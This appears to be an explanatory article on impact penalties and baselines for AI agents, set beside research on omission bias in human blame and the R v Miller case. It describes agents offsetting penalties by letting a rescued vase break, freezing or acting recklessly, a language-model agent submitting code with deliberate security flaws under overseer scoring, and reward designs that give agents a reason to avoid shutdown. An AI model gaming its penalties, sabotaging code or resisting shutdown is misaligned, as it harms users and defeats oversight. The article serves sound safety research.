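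A natural fix is to replace the no-op with a safer default, such as following the road, but this is hard to specify without knowing the task. Lindner and colleagues consider having experts write a safe policy for each application, but they think this would be slow and sometimes impossible. They call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. Another option is to hand control back to the human, if the human is awake.

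How serious this objection is­ depends on the job.

 

Many agents can stop without causing harm. Naiff and Goel see a problem with tasks that need an unbroken sequence of actions, where a sudden interruption does harm. Driving is one such task, and so is some office work. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had never begun.

### When every action makes a difference

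Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. Because he gets apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins by one vote. Compared with a world in which the AI did nothing, the breakfast changed the government. Physical systems such as the weather are just as sensitive to small changes, so over a long enough period almost any action leads to a very different world.

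Suppose every action leads to about the same large deviation M, while doing nothing has a deviation of 0 and earns no reward. Acting is then worth r − βM, where r is the task reward. If βM is greater than the best available r, the agent does nothing. If βM is smaller, the agent acts, but the penalty is the same for every action and so doesn't affect which one it chooses. With a parcel worth 10 and M equal to 2, the robot stays in its dock whenever β is above 5. Below 5, it fetches the parcel by the quickest route, even if that means breaking vases.

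This helps explain why an agent may go straight from idle to unsafe as a designer lowers β step by step. The reference article *low impact*, on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, considers what an agent might do once the penalty no longer guides its choices. If any action the agent takes would disturb the weather as much as possible, the penalty gives it no reason not to cause a hurricane on purpose.

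The problem may also appear only after training. An agent with a simple model of the world will predict few distant effects, so the penalty could work well at first and fail once the agent becomes a better forecaster. Lindner and colleagues don't think designers should limit its forecasts in response, because an agent needs to predict side effects to avoid them. They add that sensitivity matters mainly for ordinary actions. If only firing a weapon sets off large changes, a penalty that rules it out barely reduces the agent's usefulness.

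One response is to compare only coarse features of the world and ignore the positions of atoms. This is of limited help because a changed storm changes coarse features too. A better response is to compare the probabilities of outcomes. Before the election, Alice is about as likely to win whether or not the AI makes breakfast, so making breakfast should carry almost no penalty. Lindner and colleagues favoured this approach in 2021 but knew of no impact penalty that used it.

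The article *low impact* raises the worry that, if only foreseeable effects count, an agent might release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Whether the measure would prevent this depends largely on which features it uses.

 A measure that tracked the expected number of deaths, and not the names of the dead, would still register the poison.

Using probabilities does not help when the agent's useful work is a predictable change. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that even the news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy or the development of AI. They suggest exempting the intended output from the penalty. If the AI's job is to send a message, the designer compares the actual world with one in which a random generator sent the same message. The penalty then covers everything except the message, so the message could still be dangerous.

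### Harm the agent was there to prevent

Suppose the owner buys a second robot to watch for leaks, and it sits in its dock while a pipe bursts. The robot did nothing, so her house is exactly as it would be in the inaction baseline, and the penalty is 0.

A defender of the baseline can fairly reply that the task reward should cover leaks, since stopping them is this robot's task. That works for harms the designer thought of, but designers add an impact penalty because they cannot think of everything. If the reward leaves out a harm that the agent could have prevented but did not cause, this penalty does not cover it either. The parcel robot in version A is an example.

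Comparing with a world in which the agent was never deployed works somewhat better. If a hospital replaces its night nurse with a monitoring system and the system misses a patient's fall, the fall counts as a difference, because the nurse would have prevented it. If the hospital never had a night nurse, the same fall doesn't count, even though the hospital may have bought the system to prevent falls. Under this baseline, the standard for an agent is what people would have done without it, which may be much less than its job requires.

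Backups cause a related problem. *Low impact* describes two AI systems that share a task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each can calculate that if it did nothing, the other would do all the work and the world would look much the same. Both therefore appear to have almost no impact, although together they may have a very large one. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) introduced the 1/(N + 1) score that Lagnado and Gerstenberg later applied to Katie's vote. Under this score, each system gets one half, because N is the number of changes needed to make a system decisive, and here one change, removing the backup, is enough.

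### Agents built on language models

The grid-world experiments are several years old, and many current agents are language models that write code or operate other software. Researchers have mostly studied the side effects of such agents by testing finished systems, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). One test the paper describes replaces the agent's real tools with simulated ones, so that researchers can find risky actions without causing damage.

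*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) comes closer to an impact measure. Its method saves the state of the environment, tries different kinds of action from that point, and uses the outcomes to train a controller for a language-model agent. But the controller chooses the kind of action with the highest expected utility, not the one that departs least from doing nothing.

A more direct descendant is the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, score each action a that the agent might take in state s. They also score a cautious baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to somebody else. The penalty is the sum of the differences:

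Δ(s,a) = Σ |qᵢ(s,a) − qᵢ(s,a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i. Because the method replaces one action at a time, it is closer to the stepwise baseline than to a baseline of doing nothing all afternoon. The weight on the penalty rises after a harmful action and falls after a safe one, which steers the long-run rate of harm towards a target the user sets. The mathematical guarantee depends on the agent's tendency to freeze. With enough weight on the penalty, the agent always takes the baseline action, which the proof assumes is harmless, an assumption that would fail for the highway car.

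Neither main experiment used doing nothing as the baseline. In one, a language model proposed three fixes for each of 300 real software problems, and the baseline was the fix it had spent the least effort on. Its most thorough fix sometimes contained a deliberate security flaw. In the other, the agent played text adventures that offered no way to do nothing, so the researchers used the option with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline.

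Without oversight, the software agent submitted flawed code in 55.0% of cases and solved 29.0% of the problems. With a 5% target for flawed fixes, it submitted flawed code in 5.0% of cases but solved 14.3% of the problems. Caution reduced performance much less in one of the games, where a 15% target cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no clear loss of points. Always taking the baseline option in that game, however, reduced the average score from 54 to 35.

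An agent that always submitted its least-effort fix would have solved 12.0% of the software problems. It would also have had a perfect safety record, because the experiment counted planted flaws as harm but not bugs the agent left unfixed.

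## How much less people blame harm by omission

A programmer who notices a serious bug and leaves it in place can expect her employer to complain, even though the code would be no better if she had taken the day off. If people compared outcomes only with inaction, they wouldn't blame her, just as the inaction baseline never penalizes an idle agent. One way to test whether people judge this way is to see whether they blame someone who only let a harm happen.

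Psychologists have run many relevant experiments, but usually to measure omission bias, the tendency to judge harm by omission less severely than equal harm by commission. They report the gap between the two ratings, which alone doesn't show whether people treat inaction as a zero point for blame. A 15-point gap could mean that people rate a harmful act at 80 out of 100 and the matching omission at 65, in which case inaction is plainly not a zero point, or that they rate them at 15 and 0, in which case it might be.

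### Two stories about keeping quiet

The best-known stories on the subject come from *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991). In one, John is a good club tennis player who has reached a final against the professional Ivan Lendl. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. The story has several endings, and Ivan gets a stomach ache in all of them. In some, John recommends the house dressing, either before Ivan has chosen or after Ivan has asked for the Italian dressing. In another, Ivan orders the house dressing unprompted and John says nothing.

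In the other story, Ellen sees a car accident. She knows that Lyle, who lives in her town, caused it by failing to stop, and she doesn't want him punished. She either tells the police that the other driver, Peter, failed to stop or tells them nothing.

Fifty-seven students rated every ending from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100 and explained their ratings in writing. In the tennis story, 37 of them (65%) rated John's silence less immoral than either recommendation, and one did the reverse. In the accident story, 39 (68%) rated Ellen's silence less immoral than her lie, and nobody did the reverse. Most of the remaining students saw no difference. Among the students who drew a distinction, the gap averaged 27.6 points and ranged from 1 to 70.

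Spranca and colleagues reported these counts and gaps but not how immoral the students thought silence was, so the experiment doesn't settle the test. They also left out two other stories, partly because many students had rated the behaviour in them as not immoral, so John and Ellen may seem more immoral than most people who do nothing.

### The same stories, one ending each

Reading all the endings side by side encourages students to compare them. A student who sees John recommend the dressing in one ending and keep quiet in the next may feel that the two ratings should differ. Spranca and colleagues chose this design to make it clear that John wanted the same thing each time.

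Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, removed the comparison. In a preregistered replication, they recruited 313 Americans online and gave each of them one randomly chosen ending of each story. Participants had to answer five comprehension questions correctly before they could give a rating. On a scale where 100 is the most immoral, the averages were:

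| Story and outcome | Said nothing | Acted | Silence as a share of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis, John wins | 64.3 | 77.7 | 83% |
| Tennis, Ivan wins despite his stomach ache | 70.2 | 78.9 | 89% |
| Accident, police fine Peter | 73.4 | 79.8 | 92% |
| Accident, police fine Lyle | 57.2 | 75.0 | 76% |

The omission bias replicated. People judged harmful acts more immoral than harmful omissions, by d = 0.45 in the tennis story and d = 0.47 in the accident story, where d is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. But people who read only about John's silence still thought it very immoral, so on this measure inaction is far from morally neutral.

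There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these figures. The scale ran up to "as immoral as possible to be in the situation", so John's rating of 64 is relative to the worst he could have done that evening, not to murder. The more serious problem is in the last row of the table, where Ellen's silence got 57 points even when the police fined the right man and her silence did no harm. Much of the rating must therefore concern what she was willing to let happen, which can be bad whatever baseline people use for the outcome. This fits Cushman's finding that judgments of wrongness depend mostly on belief and desire.

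Jamison and colleagues also measured responsibility by asking how much compensation the victim should receive. The gap was again moderate by the usual standard (d = 0.53 for the tennis story and 0.40 for the accident), but it was large in dollars. Because the awards varied widely, the researchers averaged their logarithms. When John won, the averages were 5.32 for silence and 7.28 for recommending the dressing, which corresponds to a roughly sevenfold difference in the typical award. Participants who awarded nothing probably account for some of that difference. People seem to discount omissions more when asked about compensation than when asked about morality.

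One result contradicted most research on regret, in which people expect someone to feel worse about a bad outcome that came from acting than from not acting, as Ritov and Baron's students did with the investors. Here participants expected the person who had kept quiet to feel more regret (d = 0.18 for John and 0.26 for Ellen), though only the difference for Ellen was statistically reliable. Because John and Ellen meant to do wrong, whereas the investors were merely unlucky, participants may have read "regret" as remorse and expected slightly more of it from the person who kept quiet. Jamison and colleagues also suggest that participants may have expected John to regret not having tried harder to win.

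### The average gap

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2021) combined 49 results from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average gap between ratings of acts and omissions was g = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The statistic g is d with a small correction for sample size. If the two sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.45 means that a random person judging the act will be harsher than a random person judging the omission about 62% of the time. That figure would be 54% at the low end of the interval and 71% at the high end.

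The effect was stronger when people judged morality or blame than when they decided what to do. Tests for publication bias, journals' tendency to print positive results, were inconsistent, but the effect remained after most corrections for it.

The interval is wide partly because the studies differ so much. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, a preliminary poster by the same researchers, estimated that about 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. It also put the average gap at 0.80, nearly twice the published figure. Because the estimate changed so much between the two versions, it deserves some caution, though the existence of the effect is better established than its size.

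### How close to zero omissions come

Like a single gap, a meta-analysis of gaps does not show the absolute ratings, so those have to come from individual studies. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, collected them for twelve offences. They had 151 students read two versions of each offence. In the pair about buying sex, one man pays a masseuse an extra $20 for sex, while another gives her a $20 tip and does not stop her when she initiates sex. The students assigned prison time for each version and rated how wrong it was from 0 to 100, on a scale with fixed reference points that included 1 for a noise disturbance, 10 for an assault with a lead pipe and 35 for a fatal stabbing.

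| Offence | Wrongness, omission | Wrongness, commission | Months in prison, omission | Months in prison, commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury (the victim falls from a ladder) | 11.81 | 19.96 | 1.19 | 7.28 |
| Theft of $20 | 5.03 | 9.95 | 0.26 | 2.18 |
| Cheating in an exam | 6.16 | 9.77 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Euthanasia | 12.55 | 17.54 | 10.03 | 15.03 |

Across the twelve offences, the students rated omissions 51% to 84% as wrong as the matching acts. They rated injuring somebody by omission slightly worse than the assault with the lead pipe. DeScioli and colleagues excluded anyone who rated both versions of an offence at zero, which raises some of the averages, but nobody gave two zeros for injury or theft.

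The results for prison time were different. On average, students gave the injury by omission 16% of the sentence they gave the act, and the theft by omission 12%. A few long sentences can raise an average, so many students probably gave the omissions no prison time. For this kind of punishment, inaction is close to a zero point. But people can think somebody behaved badly without wanting to imprison him. Spranca and colleagues noted in 1991 that very few states or countries had laws for prosecuting people who fail to help.

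Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, had people punish one another with real money rather than hypothetical sentences. In their game, a player who pressed a red button earned 40 units and cost a victim 120. Other players could then pay 40 units to press a green button and restore the victim's money. If nobody did, a bystander could propose fines for those who had pressed red and those who had refused to press green, and the victim could accept or reject the proposal. The punishers paid 1 unit for every 3 units of fines.

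In the first study, which had 210 players, bystanders proposed fining the omitters in about 40% of the harmful rounds and the actors in about 50%. Of the players who ever proposed a fine, 78% proposed one for an omitter at least once. The gap was wider in the second study, which had equal numbers of potential actors and omitters. The average proposed fine there was 4.17 for acts and 1.17 for omissions.

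This is better evidence against a zero point than the tennis story. John hoped that Ivan would fall ill, but a player who refused to press green may only have wanted to keep her money. People paid to punish her even though the victim would have lost just as much if the player had been unable to press anything.

Spranca and colleagues tested the zero point most directly, though their participants rated decisions rather than blame. They asked 48 people to imagine an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that would prevent this but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Other versions swapped the two risks. Participants rated both treating and doing nothing from −100 to 100, where 0 meant neither good nor bad.

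If people treated inaction as the zero point, they should often have rated it zero. Leaving aside nine cases where both options got zero, they did this in 18 of 288 cases, compared with 7 for treatment. Inaction's average rating was between −35 and −38 when it was the riskier option, depending on who was deciding, and above 60 when it was the safer one. Treatment averaged between −52 and −68 when it was riskier. People mostly rated inaction like any other choice, though less harshly than treatment when it was the riskier option.

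### Why omissions get less blame

Many people say that omissions are less bad because they cause less. In the tennis story, 26 of the students who showed omission bias gave clear answers about causation. Of these, 22 said that John played a greater causal role when he recommended the dressing, and that this justified their ratings. Cushman and Young (2011) propose more generally that people first judge cause and intention, then base their moral judgments on both.

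The students' explanations are only suggestive, because someone who already thinks John is worse may look for a causal difference to justify it. Handfield and colleagues asked players about causation separately. On a scale from 1 to 7, players' agreement that the choice was a cause of the loss was 5.3 for pressing red and 4.4 for refusing to press green. The researchers found no reliable link between this difference and the difference in fines, but with only 23 groups they could easily have missed one. People's views of what is normal also affect which inactions they count as causes.

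Another experiment by Spranca and colleagues helps show what people mean when they say that an omission caused nothing. Twenty-seven participants imagined being a soldier who wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one ending, the antenna points the wrong way and he leaves it alone. In another, he happens to be blocking the antenna and stays where he is. He does nothing in either case, but 14 participants thought blocking the antenna was worse, and none thought it was better.

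A baseline in which the soldier takes the no-op doesn't distinguish these endings, because he matches it in both, but a baseline in which he is absent does, because the message would have arrived without him standing there. About half of the participants therefore seem to have compared his behavior with something closer to his never having been present. The robot that stands still in a doorway is in the same position as the soldier.

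People may also blame omissions less because they seem less intentional. Someone who does nothing may not have noticed the danger, while someone who acts usually has a purpose. Jamison and colleagues found that participants rated the omissions as less intentional (d = 0.28 for John and 0.58 for Ellen), even though the stories described what both characters were thinking.

Spranca and colleagues tried to hold intention fixed. In a new version of the story, John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of 36 participants, 33 said that John's intention was the same as in the version where he recommends it. Ten of those 33 still thought that recommending it was more immoral, and none thought the reverse. Intention therefore can't fully explain the bias, but the bias was less common than in the original experiment (65%). Other details had changed too, so we can't tell how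 much of the drop came from intention.

Omissions also leave less evidence. In *The omission effect in moral cognition*, DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011) argue that accusing somebody is risky unless others will back the accusation, and that it is hard to prove that a person chose to do nothing. In their stories, someone could rescue a victim or opt out by pressing a button that clearly had no effect on the victim. Participants judged people who pressed the button as harshly as people who had directly caused a death.

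This is hard to explain by causation, because pressing the button changed nothing for the victim, yet the leniency disappeared. It is easier to explain by intention, since pressing the button also proves that the person noticed the danger and made a decision. One could also object that pressing a button is an action, so the story no longer describes a pure omission. Still, comparing what happened to the victim with and without the press would show no difference, even though people's judgments changed a great deal.

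People seem to know that others judge omissions less harshly than actions. *The omission strategy*, a 2011 paper by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, describes a game in which one player could take another's money either by acting or by failing to act. Players chose the omission more often when a third party could punish them.

### The argument about vaccines

Research on omission bias began largely with vaccination. In 1990 Ritov and Baron argued that some parents refuse vaccines because a death from the vaccine would seem worse to them than a death from the disease. Suppose a disease kills ten in every 10,000 unvaccinated children and a vaccine kills five in every 10,000 who receive it. A parent who refuses the vaccine accepts twice the risk to avoid causing a death herself. Jamison and colleagues write that Asch and others later extended the finding from imagined choices to real ones.

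Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, dispute this, concluding that there was no convincing evidence that a general omission bias plays any important role in vaccination decisions. They found that the wish to avoid regret led some people to favour vaccination and others to oppose it. In two follow-up studies, few respondents mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices.

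Part of the dispute is about method. Critics object to asking people what level of vaccine risk they would accept, because this requires them to trade off small probabilities. They would prefer to ask people whether they would vaccinate. Real decisions are also hard to interpret, because parents who believe vaccinating is more dangerous than not vaccinating could refuse without any omission bias. A summary by the public radio station WPSU (2015) describes a study in which parents who objected to a vaccine were more likely to hold this belief.

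Connolly and Reb's objection seriously challenges claims about why parents refuse vaccines, but it matters less for blame. Parents are deciding what to do, and the meta-analysis found weaker effects for decisions than for moral judgments. Even if omission bias didn't affect vaccination, people could still judge John more leniently for keeping quiet.

### Is the difference a mistake?

Spranca and colleagues think that blaming people less for harmful omissions is usually a mistake. They consider cases where an act and an omission involve the same knowledge, intention, effort and result. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested that the only difference left is the number of ways to bring the result about. John has few ways of getting Ivan to eat the dressing and countless ways of not stopping him, and it is hard to see why that difference should matter morally.

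On their account, it usually makes sense to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, because omissions often come from ignorance and acts more often come from malice. People then apply this rule even when that difference is absent. The rule is also convenient, because people who feel responsible only for the harm they cause don't have to worry about all the harm they could prevent.

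Their best evidence comes from the medical choices. In 19 of 144 comparisons, participants preferred doing nothing even though that carried the higher risk of brain damage. They preferred a riskier treatment in only 3 of 144. Some of these choices were about the participant's own care, where nobody else's rights were at stake and it is difficult to see any benefit in taking the extra risk.

The case against the people who judged John more leniently is weaker. Spranca and colleagues assumed that the endings did not differ morally and called any difference in the ratings a bias, so the ratings alone cannot show that the assumption is right. They also conceded in a footnote that a harmful act may be better evidence of bad character than a harmful omission, which could affect how someone rates John's morality.

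Other philosophers, including Frances Kamm and Bonnie Steinbock, hold that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters in itself. One defense of this view compares what the victim can complain about in each case. If John recommends the dressing, he takes away a good night's sleep that Ivan would have had if John had left him alone, whereas if John keeps quiet, Ivan loses only something he needed John's help to keep. People may have a stronger claim to be left alone than to be helped.

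This argument relies on a comparison with inaction and gives that comparison some moral standing. It implies only that Ivan has a weaker complaint when John keeps quiet, not that John is blameless.

Another defence is based on freedom. Everyone is failing to prevent countless harms, and if the duty to prevent harm were as strict as the duty not to cause it, people could do little else. One student made a similar point, saying that Ellen had a right to mind her own business. This is a good reason not to demand constant rescue, but it hardly excuses John, who could have warned Ivan in one sentence.

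Handfield and colleagues offer a practical reason for punishing acts more. One person drops a piece of litter on a beach, but many people could pick it up, so punishing the person who dropped it takes fewer resources. Their players responded only modestly to this. They spent about 0.6 units less on punishing somebody who shared responsibility with another player, and about 1.1 units more on punishing an act than an omission. About half the players thought it fairer to punish the act, 30% thought the two equally fair to punish, and 19% thought it fairer to punish the omission.

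The asymmetry therefore looks like a mistake when people accept a greater risk for themselves to avoid acting, but it is much easier to defend when they are judging what one person did to another.

### How much weight inaction carries

A rough calculation shows what the size of the effect implies. Suppose that people blend two comparisons, one with inaction and one with what the person could have done instead, and give the first a weight w between 0 and 1:

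blame = w × (harm compared with inaction) + (1 − w) × (harm compared with the alternative)

If an act causes a harm H that the person could have avoided, both comparisons give H, and so does the blend. If the person merely allows H, the comparison with inaction gives 0 and the blame is (1 − w)H. An omission should therefore receive 1 − w times as much blame as the matching act. If inaction were the only comparison, w would be 1 and omissions would receive no blame.

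The immorality ratings from Jamison and colleagues imply a w between 0.08 and 0.24, and the wrongness ratings from DeScioli and colleagues imply a w between 0.16 and 0.49. The fines in Handfield and colleagues' second study imply about 0.72, and the prison sentences for injury about 0.84. Inaction is not the only thing that counts on any of these measures. The studies were not designed to estimate w, and the ratings also reflect intentions, which the formula ignores. But the differences between the measures are large enough to suggest that inaction counts for more when people decide on a punishment than when they judge how wrong something was.

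The other comparison in the formula is harder to define, because John could have warned Ivan, distracted the waiter or knocked the plate off the table, and the formula does not specify which of these he should have done.

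## Whether the comparison starts at the beginning or at the last step

Comparing an outcome with inaction also requires deciding when the inaction begins. Suppose the robot knocks the kitchen tap on at noon and drives past it five minutes later. The floor would be dry if the robot had done nothing since the morning, but just as wet as it is now if it had done nothing only since 12:01.

The inaction baseline starts at the beginning of the run. Designers have also tried restarting it at every step, mainly because a baseline that starts at the beginning gives agents a reason to undo their own good work.

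### Putting the vase back

In the standard example, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a fall. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent 50 points for lifting the vase off the belt, in an episode of 20 steps. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase can count as a deviation and incur a penalty for as long as it survives. The agent can stop the penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

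A simplified sum illustrates the incentive. Suppose that every step with the vase off the belt costs 3 points:

| What the agent does | Total |
|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 |
| Lifts it off and keeps it safe for 19 steps | 50 − 3·19 = −7 |
| Lifts it off and puts it back after 2 steps | 50 − 3·2 = 44 |

The agent does best by collecting the reward, then putting the vase back and letting it break. Keeping the vase safe is worse for the agent than never touching it. A smaller penalty doesn't solve the problem, because with a penalty of c per step, putting the vase back beats keeping it safe by (50 − 2c) − (50 − 19c) = 17c, which is positive for any c above 0.

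Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to the way designers write rewards. A designer usually rewards a sign that the task is finished, such as lifting the vase, and leaves out the consequences that made the task worth doing, such as the vase staying intact. The agent therefore gets no reward for the intact vase to balance the penalty for it.

### Starting again at every step

The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only:

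s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾

The number in brackets is the time when the agent goes idle. It is always 0 in the inaction baseline, but here it is always one step ago, so this baseline includes everything the agent did before then.

In the simplified sum, the agent now loses 3 points once for lifting the vase, because doing nothing at that step would have left it on the belt. One step later, the vase is off the belt in both the actual world and the baseline, so there is no further penalty. An agent that does nothing more ends with 50 − 3 = 47. Putting the vase back is a new change that loses another 3 points and leaves 44, so the agent no longer gains by offsetting.

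The experiments bear this out. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with the stepwise baseline kept the vase safe. With the inaction baseline, the result depended on the deviation measure and on whether it took distance into account, that is, whether a state counted as harder to reach when it was more steps away:

| Deviation measure, with the inaction baseline | Distance counts | Distance ignored |
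|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Puts the vase back | Keeps it safe |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Puts the vase back | Keeps it safe |
| Relative reachability, all changes | Puts the vase back | Puts the vase back |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Mixed | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, all changes | Puts the vase back | Not tested |

Agents with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 on this test, while several of the penalised agents scored 0. The scores depend on whether lifting the vase is penalised. A measure that counts only permanent losses doesn't penalise it, so the agent has no penalty to offset. The mixed result is the exception, and the researchers suspect that training had not settled.

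A designer could therefore avoid offsetting without the stepwise baseline, by using a version of relative reachability that counts only losses and ignores distance. The agent would then receive no penalty for any change it could reverse, however inconvenient, such as leaving every cupboard in the kitchen open.

### Damage that comes later

Restarting the comparison at every step can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the only difference is that the vase is in the air instead of in the agent's grip. By the time it hits the ground, the agent has since taken another action, and the vase would have broken with or without that action, so the breakage never counts as a difference.

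Designers deal with this by adding inaction rollouts, which are forecasts of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. They compare a forecast from the actual state with one from the baseline state. In the first forecast the falling vase breaks, and in the second the agent is still holding it, so the measure penalizes the agent for the breakage as soon as it lets go.

Turner and colleagues compared the forecasts at a single later time, which is simple but misses any damage after that. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every future step, giving later steps less weight:

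RV(s) = (1 − γ)·Σ γᵏ·V(sₖ)

Here V(sₖ) is the value of the state k steps into the forecast, such as how easily the agent could reach a particular state from there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose V is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it has broken. A vase that never breaks gives RV = 1, and one that breaks after n steps gives 1 − γⁿ, so the difference is γⁿ. With γ at 0.9, a vase that breaks after 2 steps adds 0.81 to the deviation, and one that breaks after 20 steps adds only 0.12. An agent could therefore reduce its penalty by delaying the damage. Setting γ closer to 1 weakens this incentive but requires the forecast to be accurate further ahead.

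Rollouts also assume that the agent will do nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the forecast, the agent does nothing to prepare for landing, so a safe jump may look dangerous. They suggest forecasting with a different policy, such as the one the agent is following.

### The open door

A more serious problem remains even with accurate forecasts. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to go to a shop and opens the front door to leave the house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

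With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because in the rollout it does nothing afterwards and the door stays open. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing would let the vase break, so the baseline includes the broken vase. The agent then has no reason to close the door, since closing it would not remove the earlier penalty and leaving it open would not add to it.

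With the inaction baseline, the agent would have stayed at home and the vase would be intact, so a broken vase counts as a difference. The agent can avoid it by closing the door. This is also offsetting, since the agent undoes an effect of its own action, but here offsetting is desirable. The 2020 paper therefore recommends running the baseline from the start, whereas in the earlier paper on relative reachability, the stepwise baseline was among the best choices.

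A post by Krakovna on the Alignment Forum, which Flo summarised for the *Alignment Newsletter*, makes the same point with a higher-stakes example. An agent accelerates along a straight road. If it then does nothing, the car keeps its speed, runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The agent is penalised for the collision when it accelerates. After that the collision is the default, so the agent gets no penalty for letting it happen and would probably be penalised for stopping.

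In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say that a baseline is supposed to remove outcomes that the agent did not cause, even bad ones. By that standard the stepwise baseline removes too much, because the agent caused the car to be moving. The agent is penalized for this once, when it may have had no other way to do its task, and the penalty has no effect on what it does at the red light.

Lindner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of offsetting. Offsetting is undesirable when the agent reverses a consequence of completing its task, such as the vase being safe, and desirable when the agent reverses something it did only as a means, such as opening the door. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues called offsetting an unsolved problem that required a new baseline.

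### Attempts to keep only the good kind

One proposal, from the post that Flo summarised, keeps the inaction baseline but changes the reward. The agent earns points in every state where the task remains done, not just once for completing it. If the agent earned 5 points for each step with the vase safely off the belt and still lost 3 to the penalty, it would gain 2 points a step by leaving the vase there.

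Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough for the agent to ignore harmful side effects of the states it rewards.
- Some tasks have no point at which they are finished, because the agent earns rewards throughout.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The third objection seems the most worrying, since designers introduced some of these penalties partly to stop agents from resisting shutdown.

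The post also offers a hybrid, in which the comparison starts at the beginning but restarts whenever the agent receives a reward. After the agent lifts the vase and collects its 50 points, the new baseline is a world in which the vase is already off the belt, so the agent has no reason to put it back. On the way to the shop, the agent has not yet earned anything, so the comparison still goes back to the house and the agent still has a reason to close the door. The hybrid gets both examples right, but it depends on rewards being rare. If the agent earned a point for every step towards the shop, the comparison would restart at every step, and the hybrid would become the stepwise baseline.

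Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would leave alone anything that results from reaching its goal and would be free to undo everything else. This method requires a correct graph and a task with a definite goal, and they leave open how to handle tasks that have no such goal.

Not every fault of the stepwise baseline comes from its constant restarting. Stuart Armstrong showed that impact penalties can make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time, so that it would benefit from restricting its own later choices. In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong concludes that the restarting isn't responsible. The inconsistency comes from penalties that calculate the best the agent could do from each state, as attainable utility does.

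### The tap that the robot turned on

In version C of the kitchen case, the robot accidentally knocks the tap on. This resembles the open door, except that the robot did not need to touch the tap to fetch the parcel. The reward, β and the deviation measure are the same as before.

| Baseline | Leaves the tap running | Closes the tap early |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 10 − 2·2 = 6 | 10 − 2·0 = 10 |
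| Stepwise, no rollouts | 10 − 2·0 = 10 | 10 − 2·0 = 10 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | 10 − 2·2 = 6 | 10 − 2·2 − 2·2 = 2 |

Without rollouts, the impact measure never penalizes the robot for the flood. One step after the knock, the sink is still nearly empty. When the water reaches the floor, it would have done so whatever the robot had done in the last second.

With rollouts, the robot loses 4 points for knocking the tap, because the forecast now includes a full sink and a flooded floor. It loses nothing for driving past the tap, since the kitchen would flood anyway if the robot stood still. It loses another 4 points if it closes the tap, because that prevents the flood that would now happen if it did nothing.

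If the measure counted only losses, it would not penalize the repair, but as in version A, the robot would still have no reason to make it.

A robot that loses 4 points whenever it hits the tap will learn to steer around it, and for damage that nobody can repair, that is all a penalty can achieve. But once the tap is running, the stepwise baseline puts the robot in the same position as in version A, where the owner left the tap on herself, so the robot's part in starting the water no longer affects what it does.

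The owner will probably remember the knock, though she may forgive it because it was an accident. But if she learns that the robot turned the tap on and then drove past it on the way back, she has a second and probably better complaint about its failure to turn the tap off, which the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize.

### A legal duty to deal with a danger one has created

English criminal law recognises this second complaint. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep on a mattress while smoking. He woke to find the mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld his conviction for arson. Lord Diplock reasoned that someone who accidentally creates a danger and then notices it must take the steps within his power to deal with it.

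Neither inaction baseline gives this result. If the comparison starts when Miller woke up, it shows no difference, because he did nothing. If it starts before he lit the cigarette, the whole fire counts as his effect, but it would count even if he had never woken up, and his guilt depended on what he did after waking.

The court used both moments for different purposes. The defendant had a duty to act because his cigarette had started the fire. A stranger who saw the smoke through the window and walked on would normally have committed no crime. Whether the defendant broke his duty depends on what he did after waking, compared with calling the fire brigade, which is an action.

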